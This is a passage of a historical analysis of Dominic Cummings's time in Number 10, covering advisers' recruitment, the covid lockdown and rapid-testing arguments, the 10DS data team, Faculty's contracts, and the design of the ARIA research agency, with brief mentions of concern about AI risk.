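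He told Patel that he spent a lot of 2020 "in bunkers without phones", talking to officials about the state of Britain's nuclear weapons and the safety of the sites and equipment that support them. He called what he learned "absolutely horrific". In his account, successive governments had put off difficult repairs and decisions, and secrecy had made it easier to hide the results. He said that tens of billions of pounds of necessary spending did not appear in the official accounts. Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the details are secret. It is easy to believe that he held the meetings, since he had written about badly guarded missile sites before he took office and spent much of 2020 on defence procurement.

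The biosecurity meeting took place in the summer of 2020. Cummings told Patel that he organised it because of covid, when he and his colleagues were wondering whether the virus had leaked from a laboratory. He brought a young scientist called James, who had been doing neuroscience at Janelia, an American research institute, and did not tell the officials who he was. The officials tried to reassure Cummings that what he was worried about was impossible, or science fiction, or ten years away. At the end Cummings asked James what he thought, and James replied that he had done nearly all of it himself in the laboratory in the previous two or three years.

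Cummings did not give a surname, but the description fits James Phillips, who had joined Number 10 that April. The story is plausible because neuroscientists routinely modify viruses to carry genes into brain cells, so one of them might well know more about what was possible than an official who had never done such work. But Cummings told it three years later, as an example of an outsider showing up the experts, a kind of story he favours. He did not say what the officials had called impossible, so it is hard to judge how wrong they were, and he mentioned no decision that came out of the meeting. He added that it would be wrong to conclude that the whole biosecurity system was a disaster.

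If the account is accurate, Cummings dealt with a risk he took seriously by calling in the responsible officials and bringing someone who could judge whether they were right. He had that person listen first, then asked for his opinion. He could have done the same for AI, since DeepMind was in London and he had been to OpenAI, but he described no such meeting to Patel.

### What AI researchers told Phillips

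Phillips gave the best evidence that people in Number 10 talked to AI laboratories about the dangers. In *Mind games*, a Spectator article of 28 October 2023, he wrote that his team "would often speak with frontline artificial intelligence researchers" and became increasingly concerned. Researchers at technology companies said they were much closer to superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence, than anyone was saying in public. According to Phillips, some were frightened by their own work. They did not know how to control the systems, which were doing things they could neither understand nor predict.

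Phillips named no researcher or company and gave no dates, and he stayed in Number 10 for almost two years after Cummings left. The description of unpredictable systems suggests that many of the conversations took place after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. Phillips told Yudkowsky that one change in the past few years was the realisation that very large amounts of data and computing power produced effects nobody could predict. GPT-3 was the first widely known example on that scale. The team's alarm may therefore have grown mostly after Cummings left, and the article does not show how much of it came before the National AI Strategy of September 2021.

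Another of Phillips's recollections does have a date. According to Dunn, he met a group of MPs in 2021 to warn them about AI, and one of them asked him, "What's AI?" But Dunn reports a warning that somebody else's politics could be built into AI models, not that people could lose control of them. Each story suits the article it appeared in. Phillips was arguing in the Spectator for the regulation of superintelligence, days before an international summit on the subject, and Dunn was writing about the power that foreign AI companies might gain over British politics. Phillips may well have worried about both dangers in 2021, but it is uncertain which he talked about more.

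There is no particular reason to doubt that the conversations took place. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, gave Number 10 advice on covid in 2020, and Warner had come from an AI company, so the advisers had contacts in AI. Phillips did not say whom his team told about what they had heard, or whether anyone wrote it down. Few of their colleagues could have judged such a warning. Like Warner, Phillips found few specialists in government, and he told Dunn that technical expertise was "very often completely absent".

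### The search for documents

There is no known unit, budget or written instruction on AGI from Number 10 in these years. The nearest thing to a unit was the data science team that Cummings started to build in January 2020. In March 2023 he wrote that one of the team's purposes had been to help Number 10 deal with AI generally. He was describing his own project three years later, and "AI generally" could mean anything from better forecasts of hospital admissions to the risk of extinction.

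Cummings gave the Covid Inquiry a list of what he had worked on apart from the pandemic. It includes science, technology and data, the civil service, national security, defence procurement and the government's review of foreign and defence policy. He named UKRI, the main public research funder, and ARIA, the new research agency, but not AI. AI could fall under technology and data, and the inquiry had not asked him about it. But he wrote the list in October 2023, when AI was in the news every day and he had been telling interviewers about his T-shirt, so he would probably have included any substantial AGI project he had run in Number 10.

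Cummings (2021) had also left AI out of an earlier summary, *Why I went to No10 in summer 2019*, which he wrote in July 2021, long before ChatGPT. He explained that he had worked for a man he thought unfit to be prime minister because he wanted to end the constitutional crisis over Brexit and saw a "chance to improve science, defence, Whitehall and more".

The lack of documents proves little, because the gap in Warner's emails is not the only one in the record. Cummings said officials and advisers were told to regularly delete work messages from their personal phones. He deleted some chats in the summer of 2021, after hackers had targeted the phones of the prime minister's staff and then his own, though he said he first took screenshots of the crucial ones. In spring 2020 he had asked the Cabinet Office to preserve the email accounts of everyone senior in Number 10, but it only partly did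 so. Former colleagues told him they had paper copies of emails that electronic searches failed to find.

The official registers of meetings would not settle the matter either. Special advisers had to declare meetings with newspaper owners, editors and other senior media figures, but not with scientists or companies, so Phillips and his colleagues could have spoken to DeepMind regularly without having to declare it. Ministers had to publish their meetings with outside organisations, but usually gave only a few words on the purpose, so an entry for a meeting with DeepMind would seldom show whether they had talked about AGI, health data or covid.

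### Brexit, covid and the time that was left

For the first five months, Brexit took up most of the government's attention. Johnson had no majority in Parliament, which was trying to stop him from taking Britain out of the European Union without a deal, and he might have lost office at any time before the December election. Cummings had taken the job largely to deal with this crisis, but he still found some time for science. Times Higher Education reported suggestions that he had "deluged" UKRI with requests for strategy papers.

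The election gave the government a large majority and, it seemed, several quiet years. Within weeks Cummings and Johnson disagreed about how to use them. Cummings told both Patel and the inquiry that in the first week of January 2020 Johnson asked him to spend time with senior journalists and repair relations after the fights of 2019. Cummings refused. He wanted Number 10 to stop answering the media all day and concentrate on the country's hardest problems. He thought a prime minister's time was the scarcest resource in government, because so many decisions could come only from the prime minister, and that nobody in the building had the job of protecting long-term work from the day's news. This is only Cummings's side of the argument, but his two accounts agree.

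Covid then left very little time for anything else. Cummings told Patel that on one day early in the pandemic, Number 10 had to decide whether to lock the country down while President Trump was asking Britain to join a bombing raid in Iraq and Johnson's girlfriend was furious about a newspaper story. The office was badly equipped for this. When Cummings arrived in 2019, staff could not work on a shared document. Officials argued for months about whether Google's software or Microsoft's was easier for China and Russia to spy on, and they still had not agreed when the pandemic began.

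Covid explains why AGI could not be a priority in the spring of 2020, but not why it came behind Cummings's other interests for the rest of the year. He made time for nuclear safety, biosecurity, defence procurement and the new research agency. Unlike for AGI, there were responsible officials he could meet on each of these subjects, and he knew what he wanted to change, or at least what to ask. On AGI he had called for a new global institution, which Number 10 could not have built alone.

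Johnson could have taken smaller steps, such as asking the intelligence agencies to follow Chinese AI research, as Cummings later thought a prime minister should, or inviting the laboratories to explain to ministers what they were trying to build. Cummings may have expected to get to this once Number 10 had the staff. He told the inquiry that his plan in January 2020 was to recruit excellent people and persuade Johnson to begin changing how Number 10 and the Cabinet Office worked, all within the year.

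## Whom did Number 10 recruit, and what did they work on?

Cummings began recruiting in public on 2 January 2020, when he announced in a blog post that Number 10 wanted "data scientists, project managers, policy experts, assorted weirdos". The people who worked with him over the next year included two physicists, a neuroscientist and an epidemiologist. They helped bring about the first covid lockdown, argued for rapid tests and set up a data science team in Downing Street. Very little of their known work concerned the risks of AI.

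### The advertisement

Cummings opened the post with a quotation from Yudkowsky, who thought that many governments were stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. Capable people know that in government each would be "one more face in that crowd", so they stay away, and the government remains short of capable people. Cummings's answer was to hire a group of them at once and put them close to a prime minister who had a large majority and could withstand being unpopular for a while.

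He wanted eight kinds of people. The first were mathematicians, physicists, computer scientists and data scientists with exceptional degrees or an equivalent achievement. The next six were software developers, economists, project managers, junior researchers, communications specialists and policy experts. The eighth were "super-talented weirdos", based on characters in William Gibson's novels. He admitted that by definition he did not really know what he was looking for.

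He also set candidates some reading, which Naughton called arcane in *Cummings*, a column for the Observer. One paper was about how physicists detect early signs that a system is about to change abruptly, a method that Cummings thought might work for epidemics. He gave economists two papers from a 2015 issue of the journal Science. The first describes both brains and computers as making the best use of limited computing power. The second is about how closely a machine can approach the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, and what rules would make a crowd of such machines behave well together. That question is related to the alignment problem, but Cummings wanted people who could use such work to improve economic models and government decisions.

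Candidates were told to email a private Gmail address. The New European's *Boris Johnson adviser will not be allowed to directly hire* reported that security experts had complained the adviser was putting the country at risk by conducting government business through an American email provider.

### The objections and Number 10's reply

Dave Penman, head of the FDA, the union for senior civil servants, called the search for people who think differently a "laudable aim". In the FDA's *Prime Minister's aides don't fully understand the modern civil service*, he objected to how Cummings planned to do it. Officials win their posts on merit and the prime minister cannot in practice sack them, so they can give him advice he dislikes. Penman doubted that people would do the same if Cummings had picked them for sharing his beliefs and could sack them. He also asked whether the jobs were permanent,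 and whether the recruits would be expected to work for a later government.

Cummings had asked for very clever young people just out of university, and had warned that he would get rid of people within weeks if they did not fit. The Independent reported that employment lawyers had warned the call was probably unlawful, and quoted a description of its language as "quite outrageous from an employment law perspective".

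Number 10 replied within days that Cummings had no authority to appoint civil servants and had only been seeking "expressions of interest". According to Civil Service World's *'Misfits and weirdos' must apply via normal civil service HR channels*, Number 10 would not say how many posts there were, whether anyone had approved them or who would oversee the appointments. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces open competition for official posts, pointed out that it has no role in appointing special advisers. Cummings could therefore still bring people in as special advisers, the route that mattered most to him. Ben Warner had become a special adviser three weeks before the advertisement, and Phillips became one in April.

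### How rationalists and effective altruists read it

The post caused some excitement among rationalists and effective altruists, who often regarded AI as an existential risk. Rationalists, many of whom had learned from Yudkowsky's essays, try to improve their reasoning and decisions. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

On the rationalists' main forum, one user posted long extracts and suggested that readers apply. Several readers were struck that someone powerful in government used their vocabulary. One urged the others to put aside their feelings about Brexit and study how Cummings had won the referendum. Another replied that burning down a building is easier than constructing one.

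The effective altruists were more interested in what they might get Cummings to do. One user pointed to the March 2019 post as proof that he already knew about alignment, and hoped that a sympathetic person would join his team and press the subject. Another agreed that he would need reminding, because people in policy jobs are easily distracted, but did not want to tie the movement publicly to him or any other politician. Someone also proposed emailing him some uncontroversial ideas, such as ways to reduce the risks from pandemics and AI arms races, and was told that cold emails are rarely a good idea.

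These comments date from January 2020, so hindsight did not influence them. They show that people worried about AI saw an opportunity in Number 10. Nobody is known to have got a job there to work on AI, and the fear of distraction proved justified within weeks.

### The people who came

Most of the known recruits came through people who already knew them. Ben Warner had worked with Cummings on the referendum. Phillips knew Cummings slightly, through a group of people interested in how research had been organised at ARPA and at Bell Labs, the telephone company laboratory where the transistor was invented. Andrew Sabisky had commented on Cummings's blog.

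| Recruit | Background | Arrived | Known work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Warner | Physics, then data science at Faculty | December 2019 | Covid strategy, government data |
| Andrew Sabisky | Forecasting | By February 2020 | Unclear; left on 17 February |
| Ben Henshall | Prime Minister's Implementation Unit | March 2020, on loan | Covid dashboards |
| Laura Pimpin | Epidemiology | Spring 2020, on secondment | Advice on covid science |
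| James Phillips | Neuroscience | April 2020 | Rapid testing, research policy |
| Catherine Cutts | Data science in the private sector | Late summer 2020, on secondment | Covid analysis |
| Laura Gilbert | Particle physics, technology business | Appointed September 2020 | Running 10DS |

Sabisky, 27, came as a contractor. He was a "superforecaster", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for amateurs who predict political events unusually well. When his appointment became known in mid-February, reporters looked up what he had said online. In a 2014 comment on Cummings's blog, he had suggested compulsory long-term contraception from puberty, to stop unplanned pregnancies from creating a permanent underclass. He had also written that black Americans had a lower average IQ than white Americans. In a 2016 interview with Schools Week, he said that the benefits of giving everyone modafinil, a drug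 that keeps people awake, were probably worth "a dead kid once a year".

On 17 February, Johnson's spokesman repeatedly refused to say whether the prime minister agreed with any of Sabisky's remarks. Sabisky resigned that evening, complaining of "media hysteria" and selective quotation. Ordinary civil service recruitment might also have missed the remarks, but one of them had been on Cummings's blog for more than five years.

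### The Warners, Hassabis and the first lockdown

Ben Warner's brother Marc began working on the covid response through Faculty, which had started work in February 2020 as a contractor to NHSX, the health service's technology unit. On 3 March he offered NHSX extra help, and he soon moved four of the company's most senior people onto the pandemic full time. In his statement to the inquiry, Marc Warner (2023) recalled that senior decision-makers were working from printed slides that were quickly out of date. One slide gave the doubling time of infections as six or seven days, when the data showed two or three. Over four weeks, infections grow 16-fold if they double every seven days and about 650-fold if they double every three.

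The government planned to slow the epidemic and flatten its peak without trying to stop it. In slides he made on 7 and 8 March, Marc Warner compared the 100,000 hospital beds available with the at least 200,000 people this plan would put in hospital, and concluded that the NHS would be completely overwhelmed. He and his brother Ben agreed that Ben should phone Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London. Ferguson then modelled much stricter measures, and his results reached Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, on 15 March. Ben Warner knew of no earlier modelling of a policy strict enough to suppress the virus.

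Ben Warner had been attending SAGE, the committee of scientists that advises the government in emergencies, since 13 February. At its 13 March meeting, he asked whether the planned measures were enough, and three of the scientists argued forcefully that they were not. David Halpern, a behavioural scientist sitting next to Warner, wrote a note saying that the country was not ready. Warner wrote a cruder assessment, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *No 10 adviser penned graphic note on UK's readiness for Covid* (2023).

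The next day Cummings wheeled a whiteboard into Johnson's office. Ben Warner explained that once the hospitals were full, people would die of covid, heart attacks and strokes that doctors could otherwise have treated. The death rate would therefore jump when the beds ran out, which the official planning figures did not allow for. Cummings then went through the implications. Marc Warner was there in case Johnson had questions about the data, and said almost nothing. Both brothers remembered Johnson accepting that the strategy had to change. Johnson announced the lockdown nine days later.

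Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, one of the few companies trying to build AGI, became involved slightly later. He was not among the people Marc Warner remembered at the meeting with Johnson, but he and Warner both attended SAGE on 18 March, when the committee advised closing schools. This gave Hassabis direct contact with the government's senior scientists about the epidemic. The minutes list him as a data scientist in a personal capacity.

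Others saw the same problem as the recruits. Ferguson had warned Ben Warner on 10 March that the worst outcome would be to adopt the existing plan and abandon it halfway. On 15 March Angela McLean, the chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence, sent SAGE a graph almost identical to the one on the whiteboard, although she had not been in the room. The brothers may therefore have brought the change of strategy forward by only a few days, but infections were doubling every three days, so even that would have made a large difference.

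Marc Warner also wanted a vaccine programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He worked with outside experts on a proposal called the BlueDot Project, named after the astronomer Carl Sagan's description of the Earth, and gave it to Cummings. The government did not adopt it in that form, and Warner did not know whether it had influenced anybody.

### The argument for rapid tests

Shortly before Phillips was due to start, Ben Warner phoned and asked him to look for things the government was missing on covid. Phillips spent about ten days calling people in Britain and America, and asked each to suggest five others who thought differently. One idea from these calls was to test whole populations quickly and often.

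The government relied on PCR, a laboratory test that copies the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. Officials put its sensitivity, the share of infected people it correctly identifies, at 99%, although Phillips thought that poor swabbing and handling made it lower in practice. The rules excluded any less sensitive test, including the cheap home tests that later became familiar as lateral flow tests. Phillips told Statecraft that testing one person in the country with a 99% sensitive test was clearly far less useful than testing everyone with a 50% sensitive one.

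In an imaginary town of 100,000 people, 1,000 are infected and the laboratory can manage 10,000 PCR tests. If it tested people at random, about 100 of those tested would be infected, and it would find 99 of them. A 50% sensitive test given to the whole town would find 500. PCR would find more only if the laboratory could test slightly more than half the population.

But health services usually give scarce tests to people with symptoms rather than testing at random. If those 10,000 people included 600 of the infected, PCR would find 594, more than the rapid test would. Phillips's argument was therefore strongest for infected people who felt well and would never ask for a test. Warner's notes from a SAGE meeting in February seem to put them at about half of all infections. A mass test must also raise few false alarms. If it wrongly flags one healthy person in a hundred, the town gets 990 false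 alarms along with its 500 real cases. Phillips said his team covered the test's specificity, its ability to avoid false alarms, when they briefed Johnson.

In an email of 28 September 2020, Ben Warner wrote that someone who waits four days for a test result will already have caused half the infections they will ever cause. He asked whether it would be better to test care home workers every other day with 50% accuracy, or once a week with perfect accuracy and a result four days late. On simple assumptions, the less accurate but more frequent test would detect infections much sooner. With the weekly test, a newly infected worker waits on average three and a half days for the test and four more for the result, or seven and a half days in all. With the frequent test, the first attempt comes after one day on average, and each miss adds two days. A 50% test misses once on average before it succeeds,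 so the worker finds out after about three days. The real advantage would be smaller, because no test works in the first days of an infection and a person whom a test misses once is more likely to be missed again.

Phillips recalled that it took months to get anyone to act on this. The officials responsible could not judge the argument themselves, so they trusted the advice of international bodies over that of a group of outsiders in Number 10. In July, somebody stopped him in a corridor to ask how worried he was about the winter, and he said it could be much worse than the spring. Cummings asked him to write the argument out, and he spent a Sunday afternoon on a 20-page paper that explained the problem, what was blocking a solution, and what a critic would have to refute to prove him wrong.

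After several experts had reviewed the paper, Cummings called a meeting with Vallance, the deputy chief medical officer Jonathan Van-Tam, directors of the medical research charity the Wellcome Trust, and others. According to Phillips, essentially everyone agreed with him. Johnson's private secretary for health said they had clearly made a mistake and arranged a letter to the prime minister.

Phillips was only partly right in believing that this could have happened in April. According to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), lateral flow devices were not consistently good enough for covid testing until the summer of 2020. The government could have changed the rules, ordered trials and recruited staff in April, but it could not have sent out millions of reliable tests.

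The July meeting did not settle the matter either. The organisation that ran PCR testing took over rapid testing as well, and according to Phillips its staff spent months asking why they were doing it. Warner's emails from the time support Phillips's account. In September Warner complained that the leaders of the testing programme had presented slides on mass testing without any estimate of the tests' accuracy.

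Phillips said that progress came only when Sir John Bell, professor of medicine at Oxford, took up the cause. Bell explained in *Witness Statement of Sir John Bell* (2025) that he was the government's life sciences champion, was close to ministers and had sat on the board of Roche, the world's largest maker of diagnostic tests. From November, anyone in Liverpool who wanted a lateral flow test could have one. Iain Buchan, who led the evaluation of the scheme, described it to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Schools, hospitals and care homes later used the tests, and the government eventually posted them to people's homes.

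### The data science team

In May 2020 Cummings and Ben Warner agreed that Warner should spend less time on covid and more on how government used data. Warner began to build a team called 10DS, short for 10 Downing Street data science. A witness for the government dated the team to that summer in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). At first the team had no staff of its own, so Warner borrowed people from the Prime Minister's Implementation Unit, the Office for National Statistics and elsewhere. Any headcount for 2020 would depend on whether it included borrowed staff.

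The team did its own analysis, checked other people's, and tried to get departments to share data. During the pandemic its members mostly worked inside other teams. Henshall helped the Cabinet Office's emergency staff improve a dashboard that had replaced their printed slides but still depended on officials typing numbers into spreadsheets. Cutts worked with the analysts on the Covid Taskforce, which coordinated the government's response.

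Warner thought that other officials would not rely on 10DS, or believe that it would last, until a civil servant ran it. Number 10 advertised the post in July and appointed Laura Gilbert in the third week of September. Warner then left the team to her, because he wanted her to follow her own plan instead of his. In 2021 Number 10 added a fellowship scheme, similar to one at the White House, that brought in technologists from outside government for about a year.

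### Faculty's contracts

Faculty attracted suspicion because of its political connections. It had worked for Vote Leave under Cummings, and Ben Warner had been one of its senior staff until September 2019. Theodore Agnew, a Cabinet Office minister, owned £90,000 of its shares. The Guardian reported in May 2020 that the company had won at least seven government contracts in 18 months, worth almost £1 million in total. Faculty replied that it had won them all through the proper procedures.

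No evidence has emerged that Ben Warner influenced the award of the NHSX contract to Faculty, though the timing looks awkward. The competition took place in December 2019, the month he joined Number 10, and Faculty won it in January. The competition was open, the customer was NHSX, and Faculty had been working for government since 2016. Marc Warner said that civil service policy did not treat his relationship with his brother as a conflict of interest. He mentioned the relationship informally when he started work and declared it formally on 1 April.

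Faculty had won the contract to help NHSX develop its use of AI, and it did its covid work under the same terms, without a new competition. Cummings then asked Marc Warner to attend two small meetings with the prime minister. Warner received no agenda or minutes and took no notes. He formally declared the relationship more than a week after the decision to lock down. The emergency excuses some of this, and for a few weeks Faculty understood the NHS's covid data about as well as anyone in the country. But Faculty gained access to Johnson that its competitors did not have, and little record of it survives apart from the recollections of those involved.

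Polling led to a similar dispute. Johnson wanted to know whether people would keep obeying the lockdown, and Ben Warner, who had worked for a polling company in the autumn of 2019, helped set up large surveys. Campaigners later challenged in court how the government had bought the surveys.

### Who was answerable for what

Newspapers criticised Ben Warner and Cummings for attending SAGE, because political advisers might influence scientific advice that was meant to be independent. Warner answered that he went to understand the advice and its basis, and spoke perhaps ten times in 18 months. That is a fair reply to the charge of political pressure, although his question on 13 March shows that an observer could affect the discussion.

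The vagueness of his position caused more trouble inside government. He learned only in early 2021 that his formal title was "Chief Adviser to the Prime Minister on Digital and Data". In the summer of 2020 he tried to help the Joint Biosecurity Centre, a new body meant to detect local outbreaks. He thought it was collecting national figures when it needed to find the school or workplace where people were catching the virus. The centre was reluctant to let him in, and he believed a senior official felt unable to give him work because nobody could hold a special adviser responsible for it. This was one reason he wanted a civil servant to lead 10DS. When infections rose in August, the government still could not tell where most of them were happening.

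Warner could see what was wrong with the biosecurity centre and had the prime minister's office behind him, but he could not fix it. This bears out a criticism that Prospect's *A Silicon Valley-style disruptor* had made of the January advertisement. The magazine welcomed the recruitment of scientists and engineers, whom the government had been seeking for years with moderate success, but thought running policy from Downing Street would be much harder. Haddon, in *Reforming the civil service needs more than a smart Dominic Cummings blogpost*, agreed with much of Cummings's criticism of Whitehall but argued that creating a new team in Number 10 would be far easier than achieving lasting reform.

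There is less evidence for Penman's fear that the recruits would only echo Cummings. In late October 2020, Cummings told a room full of officials that they seemed to agree on a four-week lockdown and asked whether anyone objected. Only Warner did, saying that it should be longer and stricter or they should not bother.

### Models and their misuse

Sceptics also doubted that models could do as much for government as Cummings hoped. One of Warner's own presentations gave them a good example. On 29 October 2020 he made three slides to persuade colleagues that they had to act on rising infections. The slides included a graph of projections from a working paper by SAGE's modelling group, which neither the group nor SAGE had approved. Two days later McLean told him that newer data pointed to a lower peak in deaths, and he told Johnson the peak might be half as high. He left the building believing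 that nobody would use the graph in public. It appeared at the press conference announcing the second lockdown, and the scientists took the blame. Warner later wrote that somebody should have redrawn the graph to show how uncertain the projections were.

Warner was more cautious than the critics might have expected. In January 2021, after Cummings had left, Number 10 asked for a "toy model" into which ministers could put their own assumptions about the pandemic. Warner opposed it because a model simple enough for ministers to use would leave out complications that even the experts could not resolve. He wanted an epidemiologist to talk to ministers instead. The biosecurity centre built the model anyway, and McLean complained that the Treasury had changed it after she had checked its quality.

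### How much of the work concerned AI risk

The AI in the recruits' documented work was narrow. Faculty's main covid product, the Early Warning System, forecast how many patients each hospital in England would admit and what kind of bed they would need. About a thousand NHS staff used it. Marc Warner wrote that it had "safety built into its core". He meant that users could compare its past forecasts with what had happened and see the reasons for each new one, so that they trusted it neither too much nor too little. These are sensible features for a program that predicts hospital admissions, but they have little to do with controlling a machine more capable than its makers.

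Ben Warner's wider brief included data protection and the new research agency, and he said most of his job was pushing government to make better use of analysis and technology. He did not discuss AGI, but this means little because he was writing for an inquiry into covid. Phillips said in 2023 that the team had talked to AI researchers about losing control of their systems, and he is the only recruit known to have said so. No known document from 2020 shows any of them working on the subject.

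Marc Warner had the most obvious official route for raising it. Theresa May's government had appointed him to the AI Council in 2019. In March 2020 he was in and out of Number 10 as an expert on hospital data, and he had the attention of Cummings and, briefly, the prime minister.

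## Why did the advisers want a British ARPA, and was it meant for AI?

The advisers' most lasting project was ARIA, their research agency, which opened in January 2023, a few months after the last of them had left Number 10. A year later, ARIA published plans for an AI safety programme, now backed by £59 million, and gave the risk of human extinction as one of the reasons for it. Cummings and Phillips had argued for the agency on other grounds, although Cummings had written about what looks like the same concern in 2019.

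### How ARPA worked in the 1960s

The US Department of Defense set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, so that no rival's technology would surprise America again. ARPA paid universities and companies to do the research rather than building its own laboratories. Its director left the choice of projects to a few managers, each with a field and a budget. A manager with a new idea usually had to persuade only the director.

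J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, took over ARPA's computing work in 1962. At the time, most computer users handed in a stack of punched cards and came back hours later for the result. Licklider imagined that everyone would have a computer that responded at once, and that a single network would join all the computers. In a 1963 memo he addressed his researchers, half jokingly, as members of an "Intergalactic Computer Network". He looked for people who shared this vision and funded them for years, without setting a deadline or specifying a machine. Some of them worked on AI, and ARPA paid for much of the early AI research at MIT and Stanford.

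His successors built the ARPANET, from which the internet grew. Phillips told Statecraft that ARPA's director, Charles Herzfeld, approved about $1 million for the network after a twenty-minute conversation with a manager. Phillips thought a government department could take years to make such a decision. People at ARPA had been discussing a network for about three years by then, so the approval was less impulsive than it sounds, but no committee had to agree to it. By most accounts, including Cummings's, the manager was Robert Taylor, who went on to build up the computing laboratory at Xerox PARC. Licklider had spotted Taylor, and an earlier director had spotted Licklider. Cummings thought this repeated good judgement about people mattered more than any procedure.

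### Why ordinary funders could not copy it

Both men said the idea of a British ARPA was not theirs, because scientists had been suggesting it for decades. Germany and Japan had already founded similar agencies. Cummings gave his fullest explanation of why Britain needed one on 17 March 2021, four months after he left government, in evidence to MPs on the Science and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2021).

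Cummings argued that almost every science funder in the world relies on committees of established scientists, who read proposals and look for papers in prestigious journals. Because a committee has to agree, it tends to choose safe, incremental ideas. It gives young researchers with odd ideas little chance, and it does not know what to do with a team that wants to produce software or a new tool instead of a paper. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped to found quantum computing, had asked his old funders whether they would support his early idea today. According to Cummings, they all said there was no chance.

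Cummings also blamed the number of people who could say no. Decisions about mathematics grants went up and down a chain from a research council through UKRI and the business department to the Treasury, and officials at every level could delay them. He had spent 18 months getting rid of one form, on which pure mathematicians had to forecast the practical impact of their work. He said Alan Turing could not have filled it in for his 1936 paper, which led to the digital computer. Officials twice announced that the form had gone, but it came back both times. In 2020 the Treasury asked for a business case for pure mathematics, and officials emailed about it for eight months until Cummings put them all in a room and the Treasury admitted its mistake.

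He concluded that anyone who tried to copy ARPA inside this system would end up with another ordinary funder. He said the same thing had happened to ARPA itself when it became much more bureaucratic in 1975.

The complaints about forms and vetoes are convincing, partly because Cummings had fought over them himself. The historical argument is weaker because ARPA, Bell Labs and the Manhattan Project are famous for having succeeded, and Cummings did not count the loosely run agencies that spent their money and produced nothing. He estimated that a few hundred million dollars of ARPA computing research had returned tens of trillions, which credits ARPA with industries that many other funders and companies built. He also told the MPs that ARPA veterans considered great funders rarer than Nobel prizewinners. If so, a new agency could still struggle to find people who would use ARPA's freedom well,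 even if Parliament granted it.

### From Cummings's living room to the Queen's Speech

Cummings told the Science and Technology Committee that Johnson came to see him on the Sunday before becoming prime minister and asked him to help with Brexit. Cummings agreed on four conditions. Johnson had to be "deadly serious" about leaving the European Union without a second referendum, double the science budget, create "some ARPA-like entity", and support Cummings in changing how Whitehall and the Cabinet Office worked. Johnson accepted the conditions, none of which mentioned AI.

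Only the two of them were in Cummings's living room, and he was describing the conversation 20 months later. Phillips also spoke of four demands, but he did not join Number 10 until the April after that conversation and presumably heard about them from Cummings. The government's early announcement of the agency supports the story. It came in the Queen's Speech of October 2019, the formal list of the government's plans for new laws, when Johnson had been in office for less than three months and had no majority to pass anything difficult.

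The agency then went into the Conservative manifesto for the December election, as The Independent's *Dominic Cummings’ £800m pet project is ‘brand in search of a product’* noted. Phillips thought this was crucial. British politicians treat a manifesto promise as something the voters have approved, and he remembered this one as a promise of "high-risk, high-reward" research. When someone in a meeting objected that the plan was risky, the advisers could reply that voters had approved taking risks. The March 2020 Budget confirmed £800 million for the agency.

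### The meetings of 2020 and the Treasury's objection

Cummings said that science funding was the main thing he worked on in January 2020, until covid interrupted it. When the work resumed, a group met twice a week in the Cabinet Room. It included Cummings, Phillips, Vallance, the head of UKRI, and officials ranging from senior to very junior. They went through the legal arrangements of other agencies and decided which rules to leave out.

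The advisers checked each decision against the pandemic by asking whether the new agency could buy tests, bring together the right experts and run a trial immediately if it had to deal with covid. Phillips, who had seen the existing system at work, said that one of the two main trials of covid treatments ran out of patients in the first wave and gave nobody a drug until June, more than two months after lockdown began.

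In September or October 2020, after a year of discussion, the Treasury announced that it had new legal advice and that the agency did not need an Act of Parliament. Cummings told the MPs that officials feared that if the law freed one body from the Treasury's rules, everybody else would want the same. He was imitating the Treasury for comic effect, but a finance ministry does have reason to worry that exemptions will spread. Without an Act, however, the agency would have depended much more on the goodwill of whoever was in office. The advisers got their Bill, although Cummings had left by the time it appeared.

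Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, said the agency had "the gestation period of an elephant" and pointed out that Cummings had been in Downing Street for 80% of it. Cummings blamed Brexit, covid and Whitehall, in that order. Research Professional News' *Government told to clearly identify the need* reports that the agency received only £50 million of its five-year £800 million budget in the November 2020 spending review. The government introduced the Bill in March 2021, and it became law in February 2022, 28 months after the Queen's Speech.

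### How ARIA is supposed to work

The UK government explained the design in a policy statement, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), published on 19 March, two days after Cummings gave evidence. The government promised that ARIA, not ministers, would choose what to fund. The main figures would be programme managers, who would join for three to five years to pursue an idea of their own. They could start and stop projects as they learned more, and could give small grants quickly, offer prizes or buy shares in companies. ARIA's leaders would decide whether to use peer review.

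The statement gives the imaginary example of an industrial engineer who applies with an idea for a personal flying machine. Within weeks ARIA pays her £50,000 to spend three months on a fuller proposal. If it is good enough, she gets £20 million over five years, and needs approval from only two people for each decision. She orders research on light materials from universities in Britain and America, hires consultants to study the transport market of 2050, and drops whatever is not working.

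The Bill exempted ARIA from the public procurement rules, so that a manager could buy scientific equipment without a long competition. It also exempted the agency from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a public body for its records. ARIA must still give Parliament accounts and an annual report, the National Audit Office audits it every year, and a minister can stop work that threatens national security.

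Phillips was proudest of what the group left out of ARIA's business case. A new public body normally needs one that describes years in advance what it will do, but he said ARIA's was essentially empty. The group did not decide how many programmes there would be, how many managers to hire or how to run recruitment. It wanted to find exceptional leaders first and let them work out the rest, and it made the board and chair responsible for the money.

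Cummings did not expect most of the programmes to succeed. He told the MPs that people who had run such agencies had all warned him that "if it is not failing, then it is failing". Pressed for a number, he suggested that perhaps a third of the projects might work out brilliantly, then said that this was probably too optimistic. The £800 million budget would pay for 40 programmes like the flying machine, at £20 million each. If a third of them worked, the agency would have about 13 successes, and if the returns were as uneven as in venture capital, one or two would account for nearly all the benefit. For many years, an observer could not easily tell such an agency from a bad one.

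The advisers wanted to give ARIA time without making it permanent, so Phillips said they added a clause that lets a minister close it without a new Act after ten years. He hoped the minister would first ask former DARPA directors and people like Demis Hassabis of DeepMind for their opinion. He feared that management consultants would be asked instead and would look for tidy paperwork.

### A brand in search of a product

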